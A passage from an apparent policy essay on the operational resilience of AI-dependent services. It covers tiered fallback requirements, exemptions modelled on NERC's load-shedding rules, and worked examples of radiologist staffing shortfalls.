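| Serious harm within days | Payments | A non-AI fallback that keeps the service within the operator's own impact tolerance, and a yearly drill |
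| Serious harm, but people and conventional software can't do the work | Defence against very fast cyber attacks | A tested shutdown plan, a second AI supplier and a plan for leaving the first |
| Inconvenience | A chatbot that gives opening hours | A notice to users when it is down |

Shelby's tiers also consider how easily a firm can replace its AI. That is useful for a firm's own planning, but a regulator should be careful about easing the non-AI fallback requirement for a service just because it has no alternative. Otherwise a bank could escape the requirement by scrapping its old payment-screening rules. The third row should apply only if the operator shows that it could not reasonably build or restore a fallback.

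Small organisations may need a different way to comply. A clinic with two radiologists could pay a larger hospital to read its urgent scans, provided the hospital counted them in its own minimum volume. If ten clinics each sent 20 urgent scans a day to a hospital that already had 300, the hospital would have 500 to read and, at 50 scans per radiologist, would need ten radiologists instead of six.

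NERC's small exception to its ban on planned load shedding is a good model for exemptions. Planners must hold open meetings and explain which alternatives they rejected, how the power cuts would affect people's health and safety, and how they intend to end the need for the exception. For cuts of 25 MW or more planned for the coming year, the regulators responsible for local electricity service must also not object. NERC then checks whether the exception would endanger the wider grid.

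Suppose the imaging department needs six on-call radiologists but can find only five. At the speed in the drill, it could read 664 scans a day with one regular radiologist absent, 39 fewer than the minimum. The regulator could exempt the department for a year if it still read every urgent scan on time, told referring doctors how long routine patients might wait, and kept recruiting. If it read 364 routine scans a day, the longest wait after 19 days would be almost 18 days instead of 14.
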